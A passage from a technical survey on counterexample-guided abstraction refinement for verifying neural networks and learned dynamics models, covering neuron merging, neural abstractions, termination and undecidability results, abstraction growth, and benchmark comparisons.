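The look-ahead rule restored the fewest neurons, but the difference-guided rule gave better accuracy on test images. In one experiment, removing too many neurons and then restoring some with the difference-guided rule produced a more accurate network than cutting directly to the same size. Chau and colleagues did not measure whether any of the rules speeds up verification.

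### How much time does merging save?

Elboher et al. and Liu et al. each compared their loop with Marabou, the solver it calls, running on the original network. A robustness query tests whether a small change to an input can change the network's decision.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved with the loop | Solved by Marabou alone | Time with the loop | Time for Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
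| Elboher and colleagues: two ACAS Xu properties | 90 | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Elboher and colleagues: ACAS Xu robustness | 900 | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |
| Liu and colleagues: digit images, smallest changes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 s | 60 s |
| Liu and colleagues: digit images, largest changes | 25 | 20 | 7 | 8,057 s | 28,465 s |
| Liu and colleagues: CIFAR-10 colour images | 48 | 34 | 16 | 11,142 s | 27,335 s |

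(The times for Elboher and colleagues are medians over the queries that both methods solved. Those for Liu and colleagues are averages that count an unfinished query as ten hours.)

The loop helped most on hard queries. It was slower than Marabou alone on the easiest digit queries. On the ACAS Xu robustness queries, it solved 88 fewer than Marabou alone, but was usually much faster on those it did solve.

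Liu and colleagues also ran the older tool on ACAS Xu robustness queries with a one-hour limit. For the largest changes, it solved 233 or 327 of 900 queries, depending on how it chose the initial merges, while NARv solved 886. The older tool's final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, more than twice the original 300. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fourfold expansion at the start.

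Cohen and colleagues also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. If the merged network's output is always at least d above the original's, the merged output can be tested against c + d instead of c. To find d, their tool subtracts an upper bound u on the original output from a lower bound l on the merged output. On B₁, f̄ is at least 2.4 and f is at most 2.0, so d is 0.4 and the threshold rises from 3 to 3.4. With this change, the loop finished 2,674 queries instead of 1,618.

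But the bound of 2.0 already proves that f stays below 3. Whenever a raised threshold leads to a proof, the bound u is already enough. If the merged output never exceeds c + l − u, then neither does l, so u is at most c. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the older tool first checked simple bounds on the original network.

All these experiments apply a network only once, to choose an aircraft advisory or classify an image, and none follows a system through several steps. Liu and colleagues also did not test their loop with verifiers that rely on enclosures.

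### Replacing complicated dynamics with a small network

The networks in *Neural Abstractions*, mentioned in the first section, stand in for known equations that give the rate at which the state changes, x′ = f(x). If a small ReLU network N satisfies

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

everywhere in the region of interest, the abstraction is x′ = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can vary over time but never exceeds ε in size. Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the abstraction, because one can choose d = f(x) − N(x) at each moment. A safety proof for the abstraction therefore carries over.

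The method finds N by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains the network on sampled states, then a certifier, the SMT solver dReal, searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the chosen bound ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and others near it to the training data and trains again. Unlike restoring neurons, this loop has no original network to return to, and a network of fixed size may be unable to meet the bound.

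After the certifier confirms the bound, the method translates the network into a hybrid automaton, a hybrid system with finitely many modes. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that some state produces defines a mode with its own linear equations. The 12-neuron network for a steam governor, for example, has 4,096 possible patterns but only 29 modes. The tool SpaceEx then computes a set containing every state that the automaton can reach within a time limit.

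The table compares this method with Flow*, an established tool that works on the nonlinear equations directly.

| System | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 10 + 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 14 + 14 | 12 | 308 s | Error grew too large (1,034 s) |
| Water tank | 12 | 6 | 49 s | No result |
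| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | No result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | 59 s | No result |

Flow* was much faster on the first two systems, so the advantage of neural abstractions is that they can handle systems other tools cannot. In the two non-Lipschitz systems, the rate of change can become infinitely steep, as a square root does at zero. Flow* relies on derivatives, but the neural method needs only a bound on the error. The examples are all low-dimensional and cover at most two units of time. Certification takes the most time, and having many modes also slows SpaceEx down.

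*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) tried two alternatives to ReLU networks. Step functions make the rate of change constant within each region, which is simpler to analyze but less precise for the same regions. They also have zero gradient almost everywhere, so training has to use a search method that scales less well than gradient descent. Sigmoid functions give a smooth approximation with no regions, but checking it requires a tool for nonlinear equations, such as Flow*.

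Edwards and colleagues also abstracted some neural ODEs, which are networks that output the rate of change, to make them more efficient to analyze. These examples come closest to a learned dynamics model because the network defines all of the dynamics, although they run in continuous time.

### Using either technique in a loop over cells

Network simplification could help compute the transitions between cells. Checking whether any state in c can move into c′ requires analyzing one application of the network. If a merged network rules the move out, the abstraction can omit that transition. Otherwise, it is sound either to restore neurons and check again or to keep the transition and risk a false alarm.

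Freezing suits this use because its constants become more accurate as cells shrink. On B₁, the second unit of f outputs at most 0.067. Freezing it at that value gives 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.967, which is at most 2.0 on B₁. One unit is then enough to rule out a transition from B₁ to C, which the merged network could not do.

The merged network N̄ overestimates the next state, but may not overestimate later ones when it is run for several steps. A state that is too high can lead to a lower state one step later, so the second output may be an underestimate. To check a whole path this way, one would first have to unroll the original network's steps into a single network and then merge neurons in that.

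A neural abstraction, which is a small network N, could instead replace a large learned model f everywhere in the loop except when replaying counterexamples. If N is always within ε of f, then a cell's successors must cover its image under N, widened by ε in every direction. A spurious counterexample might then be due to a large ε or to coarse cells, so the loop would have to either train a better N or split a cell. Certifying ε would require reasoning about both networks together, but only for a single step.

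Elboher and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both leave it to future work to combine their methods with abstraction or splitting of the input region. *Neural Abstractions* uses counterexamples to improve the network's fit rather than to split regions after a spurious path. Liu and colleagues also describe merging and restoring neurons in recurrent networks as an open problem, which is a further obstacle when the learned dynamics model is recurrent.

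## Does the loop terminate on continuous neural dynamics?

Restoring merged neurons always ends because the original network has finitely many neurons. Splitting cells also ends if the concrete model has finitely many states. If the states are real-valued, the loop can run forever, even on a small network that is safe.

### With finitely many states, the loop must end

Suppose the concrete model has N states and every round separates at least two states that shared a cell. Each split adds at least one cell, and there are at most N nonempty cells, so the loop makes at most N − 1 splits. After that many splits, every cell contains a single state. If the transitions are exact, the abstraction is then identical to the concrete model, and any remaining counterexample is real.

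*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this argument to known dynamics with a neural policy and random outcomes. The state variables are still bounded integers. A counterexample can now consist of infinitely many paths that together make the unsafe states too likely, so checking even one counterexample requires a stopping rule. The tool adds the most probable paths first. Once their total probability exceeds the permitted limit, it stops at the first path with a probability below 1 in 100,000 and, if it still cannot confirm the counterexample, refines the abstraction. Stopping early may cause an unnecessary split, but it cannot prevent termination, because only finitely many splits are possible. The guarantee has limited practical value, since only 16 of the 32 benchmark runs finished within 12 hours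 and 4 gigabytes of memory. Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous state variables to future work.

Every deployed network has finitely many states, because computers store numbers with finite precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can take at most 2^32 values, so a state with d coordinates can take at most 2^(32d). In the worked example, the cell (1, 3] contains 12,582,912 such numbers, few enough to test one by one. But the two-dimensional cell (1, 3] × (1, 3] contains about 1.6 × 10^14 states, and a loop that made a million splits per second could need five years to separate them all. With six coordinates there are about 4 × 10^42 states, too many for the bound to be useful in practice.

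Theoretical results make a shortcut that works in every case unlikely. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) studied maps whose output is rounded down to a multiple of 2^−n after every step. Deciding whether such a system can move from one region to another is PSPACE-complete in two or more dimensions. An algorithm can therefore always decide it, but the problem is as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bak and Tran also rely on finite precision in one case of their completeness theorem, and they note that their backward search could in theory follow an endless path, although they never saw this happen.

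### A safe network on which the loop runs forever

Changing one number in the worked example is enough to make the loop run forever. Replace the constant 0.9 with 1:

f(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 1.

For x between 0 and 2, f(x) = 0.5x + 1, and above 2, f(x) = 1.5x − 1. The two resting points of the original network, 1.8 and 2.2, have merged into one at 2. Below 2, each step halves the distance to 2, so a run that starts in [0, 1] approaches 2 and never passes it. Above 2, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so every run that starts there eventually exceeds 3. The initial states are all in [0, 1], so the system is safe.

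Proving this with finitely many interval cells requires a cell boundary exactly at 2. Runs from [0, 1] come arbitrarily close to 2 from below, so one of the cells they visit must extend at least as far as 2. If that cell extends any further, it also contains states from which runs become unsafe, and the abstraction has a path to the unsafe cell.

The midway rule, which solved the original example with one cut, never finds this boundary. The first cells are again A = [0, 1], B = (1, 3] and C, everything above 3. The checker returns the path A, B, C. The reachable states of B are (1, 3/2] and the bad states are above 8/3, so the first cut is at 25/12, slightly above 2. The lower piece still contains states between 2 and 25/12, and some of these move into the upper piece, which gives a new counterexample with four cells.

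| Round | Cells on the counterexample | Failure cell | Reachable states end at | Bad states begin above | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, 3] | 3/2 | 8/3 | 25/12 ≈ 2.083 |
| 2 | 4 | (1, 25/12] | 3/2 | 37/18 | 16/9 ≈ 1.778 |
| 3 | 5 | (1, 16/9] | 3/2 | 14/9 | 55/36 ≈ 1.528 |
| 4 | 6 | (16/9, 25/12] | 15/8 | 37/18 | 283/144 ≈ 1.965 |

Each round removes a spurious path and leaves a longer one. If the checker always moves to the highest cell it can, no later cut lands on 2 either. The upper edge of the reachable states is then always below 2 by a power of one half, such as 1/2 or 1/8. If the lower edge of the bad states is above 2, its distance from 2 is a fraction whose denominator is divisible by 3, such as 2/3 or 1/18. The two distances are never equal, so 2 is never the midpoint between the edges.

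Halving the cell does better here because the midpoint of (1, 3] happens to be 2. The lower half, (1, 2], has the image (1.5, 2], so it has no transition to the upper half and the proof is complete after one split. But if the unsafe states began above 4 instead of 3, halving would start from (1, 4]. Repeated halving would never produce a boundary at 2, because 2 is one third of the way along that interval.

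The example is also fragile in another sense, because adding a constant disturbance δ > 0 to every step makes the system unsafe, however small δ is. Below 2, the run now moves toward 2 + 2δ, so it crosses 2 and then grows past 3. With δ = 0.001, the run from x = 1 crosses 2 at the ninth step and exceeds 3 at the 25th.

If the network's constant is 1 − m for some small m > 0, its resting points are 2 − 2m and 2 + 2m. The system then tolerates disturbances of up to m per step, and a first cut anywhere in the window between the resting points proves it safe. The original network has the constant 0.9, so it tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1, and its window runs from 1.8 to 2.2. The window is 0.004 wide for m = 0.001 and shrinks to a single point at m = 0. As the constant rises from 0.9, the first midway cut still proves safety until about 0.96, after which it falls above the window.

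### No splitting rule works for every network

For this network, a tool could solve f(x) = x and cut at the solution. But no such improvement can make the loop end with the right answer on every ReLU network, because that would solve an undecidable problem.

The problem is reachability for piecewise-affine maps, which divide their domain into finitely many polytopes and apply a formula Ax + b on each one. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that repeatedly applying such a map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. Reachability is therefore undecidable, because an algorithm that could always tell whether a run enters a given region could also tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

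ReLU networks are continuous, so the undecidability theorem applies to them only if it holds for continuous maps, which it does. *On the relations between dynamical systems and boolean circuits* (Koiran, 1992) defines the maps as continuous and uses the earlier result that two dimensions suffice. Bazille and colleagues state the theorem for continuous maps and for whole regions of initial and unsafe states. Every continuous piecewise-affine map can be written exactly as a ReLU network, so the theorem also covers learned dynamics models with only two state variables.

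The question is open even for one-dimensional maps with two pieces, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023). The worked example also has one dimension and, for x above 0, two pieces, but it is easy to analyze by hand because f never decreases, so each run moves in only one direction.

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) shows that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit computes a weighted sum and limits it to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLUs can also do. 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

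The network stores an entire stack of symbols in one number q, written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and the top of the stack is the first digit after the point. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is therefore q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2, which is 1.25 here, and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives the correct symbol, 1. To remove that symbol, it computes 4q − 3 = 1/4, which encodes the remaining stack. To add a symbol, it divides q by 4 and then adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Two such stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the reading head.

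It follows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given unit of such a network ever takes the value 0, or whether the network ever settles into a resting state from a given start. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the first question is decidable if the units are on-off thresholds, because the network then has finitely many states. It also appears to be decidable if the units are purely linear, so the difficulty comes from combining the two.

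These constructions need unlimited precision. Each symbol on the stack takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 12 symbols exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, make the same objection to calling recurrent networks Turing complete, and add that the result assumes unlimited computation time. So although undecidability rules out a guarantee for all networks over the real numbers, it does not make failure likely on a network trained to predict the motion of a cart.

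The theorem also leaves it possible to detect every unsafe system. For any fixed number of steps, the exact encoding as constraints can be used to decide whether a run reaches an unsafe state. Bazille and colleagues proved that this bounded problem is NP-complete in two or more dimensions. Checking all runs of one step, then two, and so on will eventually find any violation that exists. A loop that does this alongside its refinements therefore always terminates on an unsafe system and can run forever only on a safe one.

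### Robust safety is enough if all the cells shrink

A system is robustly safe if, for some margin ε > 0, it stays safe even when a disturbance of up to ε is added at every step. The network with the constant 0.9 is robustly safe, but the one with the constant 1 is not.

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems, meaning those in which arbitrarily small disturbances do not make any new states reachable. The theorem covers piecewise-affine maps and two kinds of hybrid system. For the maps, the proof divides a bounded region into cubes with sides of length δ and adds a transition whenever the image of one cube comes within δ of another. Any path through the cubes is then also a run of the disturbed system, with a disturbance of less than Cδ at each step. Here

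C = L√d + 1 + √d,

where d is the number of dimensions and L limits how much the map can stretch distances. If the system tolerates disturbances of size Cδ, no false path to the target can remain.

The proof applies the stretching limit L across a whole cube, even if several pieces of the map meet inside it. This requires the map to be continuous. The paper's definition does not include that condition, but every ReLU network meets it.

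The theorem is about reaching one given point from another on a uniform grid. The same idea works for sets of initial and unsafe states and for cells of different sizes. Let F(c) be the enclosure of the image of cell c, and let the abstraction have a transition from c to every cell that F(c) touches. Take an abstract counterexample c₁, …, cₙ. Choose an initial state x₁ in the first cell, an unsafe state xₙ in the last, and any state xᵢ in each cell between them. Both f(xᵢ) and some state y of the next cell lie in F(cᵢ), so

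|f(xᵢ) − xᵢ₊₁| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − y| + |y − xᵢ₊₁| ≤ diam F(cᵢ) + diam cᵢ₊₁,

where the diameter, diam, is the largest distance between two points of a set. The chosen states therefore form a run of the disturbed system. If the two diameters always add up to no more than ε, this run would contradict robust safety, so there can be no abstract counterexample. (If the last cell is entirely unsafe, its size doesn't matter, because y itself can serve as xₙ.)

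For the loop to end on a robustly safe neural model, it is therefore enough that

- the safe states lie in a bounded region, so that finitely many small cells can cover them;
- the loop eventually makes every cell in that region smaller than any given size;
- the enclosure F(c) shrinks towards a single point as c does.

Interval arithmetic meets the last condition for any fixed ReLU network, because the width of the result is at most a constant times the width of the cell, though the constant can be large. In the worked example, f never stretches distances by more than 1.5, so with exact images the condition for cells of width h is 2.5h ≤ 0.1, and dividing [0, 3] into 75 equal cells is enough. If the network instead computes 0.5 ReLU(x) as 2.5 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x), interval arithmetic can produce an enclosure 5.5 times as wide as the cell, and the guarantee requires 195 cells. Both numbers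 are pessimistic, since one well-placed cut was enough with exact images. Smooth activation functions such as those in GRUs and LSTMs also have enclosures that tighten in this way, but the guarantee does not apply to the automaton-extraction loops for those networks, because the loops use abstractions that are not sound.

### Why splitting only the failure cell is not enough

A refinement loop is most likely to violate the second of the three conditions, because counterexamples alone determine where it splits. With the constant 0.9, a loop that always cuts at the upper edge of the reachable states never terminates, even though that network is robustly safe. The cuts stay below 1.8, so the cell containing the bad states, which ends at 3, is always more than 1.2 wide.

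Halving the failure cell can go wrong in the same way if the enclosures are loose. Suppose the constant is still 0.9 but the unsafe states begin above 2.6. The system still tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1. Halving (1, 2.6] puts a boundary at 1.8, which would complete the proof if the images were exact. But if the tool uses interval arithmetic on the version with the redundant terms, the upper bound on the next state from a cell (r, 1.8] is 5.4 − 2r, which is greater than 1.8 for every r below 1.8. The abstraction therefore has a transition from that cell, however small, to the upper cell, (1.8, 2.6], and from there to the unsafe states. The loop keeps halving the cell just below 1.8 forever. It never splits the upper cell, because a failure cell has to contain a state that some run reaches, and no run gets above 1.8.

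A simple repair is to halve the largest safe cell from time to time, even if it is not on a counterexample. With this addition and tightening enclosures, the loop ends on every robustly safe system in a bounded region. If it also checks longer and longer runs, it ends on every unsafe system too. This leaves only systems that are safe but not robustly safe, such as the network with the constant 1. The gap is tolerable for a model learned from data, because training is unlikely to determine a constant precisely enough for anyone to rely on a proof that holds at 1 and fails at 1.001.

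One cannot always tell in advance whether a system is in that gap. Asarin and Bouajjani constructed a map in which some coordinates simulate a Turing machine and an extra coordinate starts at 2 and changes only through disturbances. The run jumps to the target if the extra coordinate falls to 1, but ends if the machine halts first. A disturbance of size ε needs about 1/ε steps to lower the coordinate that far. A machine that runs forever allows enough time for this however small ε is, while one that halts does not if ε is small enough. Deciding whether arbitrarily small disturbances can lead to the target is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program runs forever. The map is discontinuous, so the construction does not carry over directly to ReLU networks.

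The result also depends on what counts as a disturbance. Asarin and Bouajjani report that in 1999 Martin Fränzle proved a similar decidability theorem for another class of hybrid systems. But Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin found that reachability remains undecidable under a slightly different definition, in which small perturbations apply to the trajectory.

The definition needs an adjustment for a neural policy that chooses among separate actions, such as turning left or right, because the closed-loop system jumps where the policy changes its choice. A cell that straddles such a boundary has an image in two separate parts, and a single enclosure around both does not shrink to a point as the cell shrinks. It helps to compute successors separately for each action that the policy takes somewhere in the cell. An abstract counterexample then corresponds to a run with a disturbance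 to each new state and an error of up to one cell diameter in the state the policy receives. If the dynamics are continuous for each action, the loop terminates on systems that are robustly safe against both kinds of error. A system may tolerate small disturbances but fail this stricter test, for instance if it is safe only because the policy switches from left to right at exactly the correct point.

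## How fast does the abstraction grow, and is refinement worth its cost?

Shrinking every cell guarantees that the loop terminates for a robustly safe system in a bounded region, but it can take more cells than any computer could store. The one-dimensional example needed 75 equal cells for that guarantee. Ten dimensions with 75 intervals each would give about 6 × 10^18 cells. Refinement is worthwhile if it avoids most of this growth without making each round too slow.

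### Cells and transitions

Each split adds one cell, but if the proof needs small cells everywhere, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving each of n dimensions k times gives 2^(kn) cells. For n = 10 and k = 5, each dimension has only 32 intervals, but there are 2^50 cells, or about 10^15, which would take about a petabyte to store at one byte per cell.

Local splitting works best when the difficult states are in one place. The loop needs only 50 splits, ending with 51 cells, to surround a single point with a cell of that same size. It does much worse when box-shaped cells must follow a slanted boundary across the whole state space. If the boundary passes through every column of cells along one axis, it touches at least 2^(k(n−1)) cells. In the ten-dimensional case, that is 2^45 cells, only 32 times fewer than the full grid. An oblique cut such as x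 + y = 1.1 can avoid this, but it makes the cells harder to compute with.

Predicates can make the number of cells grow faster, because one new predicate can split every existing cell in two. The longest of the 2023 proofs about neural policies ended with 128 predicates, which allow up to 2^128 cells, and the search can have visited only a tiny fraction of them. The extraction experiments give some idea of the growth when the network is the whole dynamics. A few of those runs produced automata with more than 30,000 states.

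The number of transitions per cell also grows with the dimension. If a cell's image is about as large as the cell, it can overlap two intervals in each dimension, and so 2^n cells in n dimensions. That makes 4 successors in two dimensions, 8 in three and 1,024 in ten. The tutorial by Peper and colleagues reports averages close to the first two of these with box enclosures, at 4.1 and 4.6 successors per cell for two systems in two dimensions and 9.6 for one in three dimensions.

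### What has to be recomputed after a split

When the loop splits cell c into two halves, it has to enclose the image of each half, which takes two new computations through the network. The images of c's predecessors don't change, so a tool that has stored their enclosures only needs to test which halves each one touches. A tool that uses a solver to check each pair of cells needs new queries for these incoming transitions too. Transitions between other cells stay the same. If c had a transition to itself, p other predecessors and s other successors, the split replaces p + s + 1 transitions with at most 2p + 2s + 4.

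Splitting a cell takes little computation on a small system, but the model check that follows can take much longer. In one of the tutorial's examples, about 1,500 splits took 113 minutes, or 4.5 seconds each. A single model check of the finished abstraction took 3.6 seconds, while building the original grid of 10,000 cells with all its transitions took 0.14 seconds, so most of the time probably went into checking the whole model again after each split. With a large network, each enclosure would take longer to compute, and model checking would account for a smaller share of the time.

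Splits also take more computation when the verifier follows a run over many steps. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) measured this on recurrent networks. Each split creates branches, and the verifier has to recompute the bounds for all later steps in each branch. Refinement gave tighter guarantees than the same method without it, but always took longer.

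### Why one cut can leave many spurious paths

Splitting a cell can turn one abstract path into many. Suppose a path enters cell c, stays there for ten steps and then moves to an unsafe cell. If the refinement loop splits c in two and every transition between the halves remains possible, each of the ten steps can be in either half, so the path has 2^10 = 1,024 versions. These allow no behaviour that the old path did not, but the model checker may return them one at a time.

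Rümmer notes that removing a path generally requires splitting more than one cell. He describes a refinement based on Craig interpolation, which derives new predicates from the proof that a path is impossible. After this refinement, no path of the same length leads to an error, but shorter or longer error paths may remain.

### Refinement against optimized grids

In the study that introduced *S^3*, Peper and colleagues compared refinement with two methods that choose a good grid without using counterexamples. Their three systems all have known dynamics:

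- The spiral is a two-dimensional linear system that has to come within 2 units of its resting point without leaving a square.
- The unicycle is the vehicle from the first section, which has three state variables and a hand-written controller.
- Mountain Car is a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Its state is a position and a velocity, and a pretrained neural policy drives it.

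Only Mountain Car contains a neural network, and none of the three has learned dynamics.

The first competitor is a fixed-aspect grid, which Weber, Rungger and Reissig proposed in 2017. All its cells have the same shape and volume, and an optimizer picks the ratio of their sides that gives the fewest successors on average. The second is the *S^3* grid, which comes from the gradient-descent method in the first section. Its objective estimates how far abstract paths can diverge from real runs within three steps. Evaluating this objective took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, while computing the exact worst-case distance took 2 to 84 seconds. On Mountain Car, the gradient-descent method made the cells narrower at high speeds, where their images spread out fastest.

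The study measures success by recall, the volume of the verified states divided by the volume of all states from which the real system satisfies the property. A recall of 0.3 means the abstraction proves the property for 30 per cent of the states where it is true. The table gives recall and total time.

| System | Intervals per dimension | Refinement | Fixed-aspect grid | *S^3* grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
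| Spiral | 70 | 0.916 in 8.6 s | 0.872 in 0.17 s | 0.872 in 0.15 s |
| Spiral | 100 | 0.939 in 24.2 s | 0.928 in 0.34 s | 0.932 in 0.30 s |
| Unicycle | 50 | 0.234 in 1,924 s | 0.220 in 143 s | 0.249 in 140 s |
| Unicycle | 100 | 0.452 in 4,262 s | 0.806 in 1,128 s | 0.786 in 1,098 s |
| Mountain Car | 70 | 0.130 in 97.1 s | 0.172 in 13.8 s | 0.234 in 12.1 s |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 0.436 in 123.5 s | 0.276 in 21.2 s | 0.300 in 22.9 s |

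Refinement had the highest recall in three of the six cases, including the finer Mountain Car model, where it verified nearly 50% more than the *S^3* grid. On the finer unicycle model, it verified much less than either grid. It was always the slowest method, taking 4 to 80 times as long as *S^3*.

A finer grid is the better choice on these systems when time is limited. On all three, the *S^3* grid with 100 intervals per dimension finished sooner than refinement at the lower resolution and had higher recall. On the unicycle, it reached a recall of 0.786 in 1,098 seconds, while refinement at resolution 50 reached 0.234 in 1,924 seconds. The comparison is less clear when memory is limited, because the finer unicycle grid has a million cells and the coarser one has 125,000.

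### How the budget affects the comparison

Peper and colleagues wanted all three methods to end with roughly the same number of cells. They therefore started refinement from a uniform grid with ten fewer intervals in each dimension and allowed it to make up the difference by splitting. With 100 intervals per dimension, this means

- 90² = 8,100 cells and up to 1,900 splits in two dimensions;
- 90³ = 729,000 cells and up to 271,000 splits in three.

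Refinement therefore had to add 19 per cent of the final cells on Mountain Car but 27 per cent on the unicycle. At resolution 50, the unicycle's share was 49 per cent. The fixed reduction of ten intervals leaves a larger share of the cells for refinement to add when there are more dimensions or fewer intervals.

The running times suggest that refinement did not always use its budget one split at a time. On the finer unicycle model, it ran for 4,246 seconds before the final model check, which took 16 seconds. If earlier checks took about as long, there was time for roughly 260 of them, so the loop must have either split about a thousand cells between checks or left most of the 271,000 splits unused. If it left them unused, its abstraction had up to 27 per cent fewer cells than the grids, which might explain part of its low recall. Recall on the unicycle is sensitive to resolution, and the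 *S^3* grid's rose from 0.249 to 0.786 when the number of intervals doubled.

Peper and colleagues conclude that the methods are complementary and propose combining them. The fixed-aspect method would choose the number of intervals in each dimension, *S^3* would place the boundaries, and refinement would then split the cells that matter for the particular property. This seems sensible, because of the three, only refinement can add detail in one place without extending a boundary across the whole grid.

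### When refinement gets stuck on cells that lead to themselves

All three properties in the comparison require the system to reach a goal, which is harder to prove with an abstraction than safety. If a cell has a transition to itself, the abstraction allows a path that stays there forever and never reaches the goal. The transition can be genuine even though every real run leaves the cell after a few steps. Staying forever in a safe cell doesn't violate a pure safety property, so these results may understate how much refinement can help prove safety.

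The tutorial by Peper and colleagues shows how much this matters by applying refinement to the same spiral, a similar unicycle, and Mountain Car under a different neural policy. The table shows the results with box enclosures.

| System | Cells before and after | Share verified before and after | Cells with a transition to themselves, before and after | Time to build and refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
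| Spiral | 10,000 to about 11,500 | 0.931 to 0.945 | 0.3% to 0.3% | 113 min |
| Mountain Car | 400 to about 6,500 | 0.081 to 0.430 | 66% to 20% | 77 min |
| Unicycle | 8,000 to about 15,000 | 0.094 to 0.045 | 28% to 16% | 34 min |

The unicycle's share of verified cells fell by half, but this doesn't show that refinement destroyed proofs. The tutorial counts cells rather than volume. Refinement nearly doubled the number of cells, and splitting an unverified cell into many small ones lowers the share even if the verified region stays the same. The Mountain Car shares are also based on cell counts, so the rise from 0.081 to 0.430 doesn't measure the increase in verified volume.

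Still, refinement compares badly with simply starting from a finer grid. For the same Mountain Car policy, a uniform grid of 10,000 cells verified a share of 0.836, and building and checking it took a third of a second. The refined abstraction had about two thirds as many cells and took over an hour. (The refinement loop in the *S^3* study needed only two minutes on its version of Mountain Car, so the implementation and the budget clearly affect these times.)

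A more direct remedy is to prove that every run leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps and then delete the cell's transition to itself. On the 10,000-cell Mountain Car grid, this raised the verified share from 0.836 to 0.895 and added less than a tenth of a second to the build time. On a large unicycle grid with box enclosures, the share rose only from 0.192 to 0.196. With tighter polytope enclosures, it rose from 0.195 to 0.401, but building the abstraction took nearly 14 minutes.

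### Letting the precision vary from place to place

Refinement is more attractive when the required precision varies across the state space. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, where the user specifies the maximum error the abstraction may have at each location. In one of their examples, the state doubles at every step and lies between 1 and 16. With a uniform tolerance of 0.5, the smallest abstraction has 32 cells. If the tolerance can grow from 0.5 near 1 to 3 near 13, eight cells are enough.

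Each cell in their abstraction has a representative point, and its only successor is the cell that contains the image of that point under f. Each cell also has a surrounding region, which can overlap its neighbours. The method must choose the regions so that f maps every state in a cell's region into the successor's region. Real runs then stay within the regions along the abstract path, so the size of a region limits the error there.

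The method first groups sampled transitions into cells with a clustering algorithm. It then chooses the regions by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the same kind of loop *Neural Abstractions* uses to train its network. Here the learner fits regions to the samples, and an SMT solver searches for a state that violates the condition.

If no permitted region works for some cell, the method splits that cell and all its ancestors (every cell with a path to it). Splitting the cell alone might not help, because its region has to contain the images of its predecessors' regions, which depend on their own predecessors. Afterwards, the method only has to solve again for the cells it split and their descendants.

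On a linear system, Coppola and colleagues started with 150 cells and finished with 171 after about 17 seconds. An earlier uniform grid for the same system had 400. On a nonlinear system, the method succeeded without refinement in 118 seconds when it started from 400 cells. When it started from 300, the first attempt failed after 69 seconds, but one round of splitting led to a solution with 358 cells after another 21 seconds. Refinement saved only about 10 per cent of the cells and a quarter of the time here.

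They also measured how the abstraction of a two-dimensional linear system grows as a uniform tolerance becomes stricter, and compared the results with those of an older method by Tazaki and colleagues.

| Tolerance | Coppola and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 152 cells in 9.6 s | 60 cells in 1.5 s |
| 0.2 | 203 cells in 8.6 s | 124 cells in 10.0 s |
| 0.1 | 1,431 cells in 93.4 s | 491 cells in 148.2 s |

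Halving the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.1 quadrupled the older method's cell count, as expected from halving the cell width in two dimensions. The newer method's count grew sevenfold, so splitting all the ancestors can add many cells that a better-placed grid would not need. The newer method was faster at the strictest tolerance, partly because it can solve independent cells in parallel.

None of these benchmarks contains a neural network. The solver accounts for most of the running time even on simple formulas, and Coppola and colleagues report that it is usually fast only with fewer than six to eight variables. With a learned dynamics model, every solver query would include the network.

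## How does refinement change when the learned model is stochastic?

The 2023 loop for neural policies checks every outcome an action can have, whatever its probability. A system is therefore unsafe if a single sequence of events leads to an unsafe state, even if it happens once in a billion runs. Many learned dynamics models predict a distribution over next states, and few of them could pass such a test. A more useful requirement limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, for example to at most 3 per cent. This changes what a counterexample is, how to check it and what to split afterwards.

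### Why one path no longer suffices

A single path usually accounts for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose that a component breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and that a broken component is unsafe. The path on which it breaks at the first step has probability 0.1, the next two have 0.09 and 0.081, and so on. The first seven add up to 0.52, so showing that the risk exceeds 0.5 takes seven paths. If the component breaks with probability 0.001 per step, it takes 693 paths.

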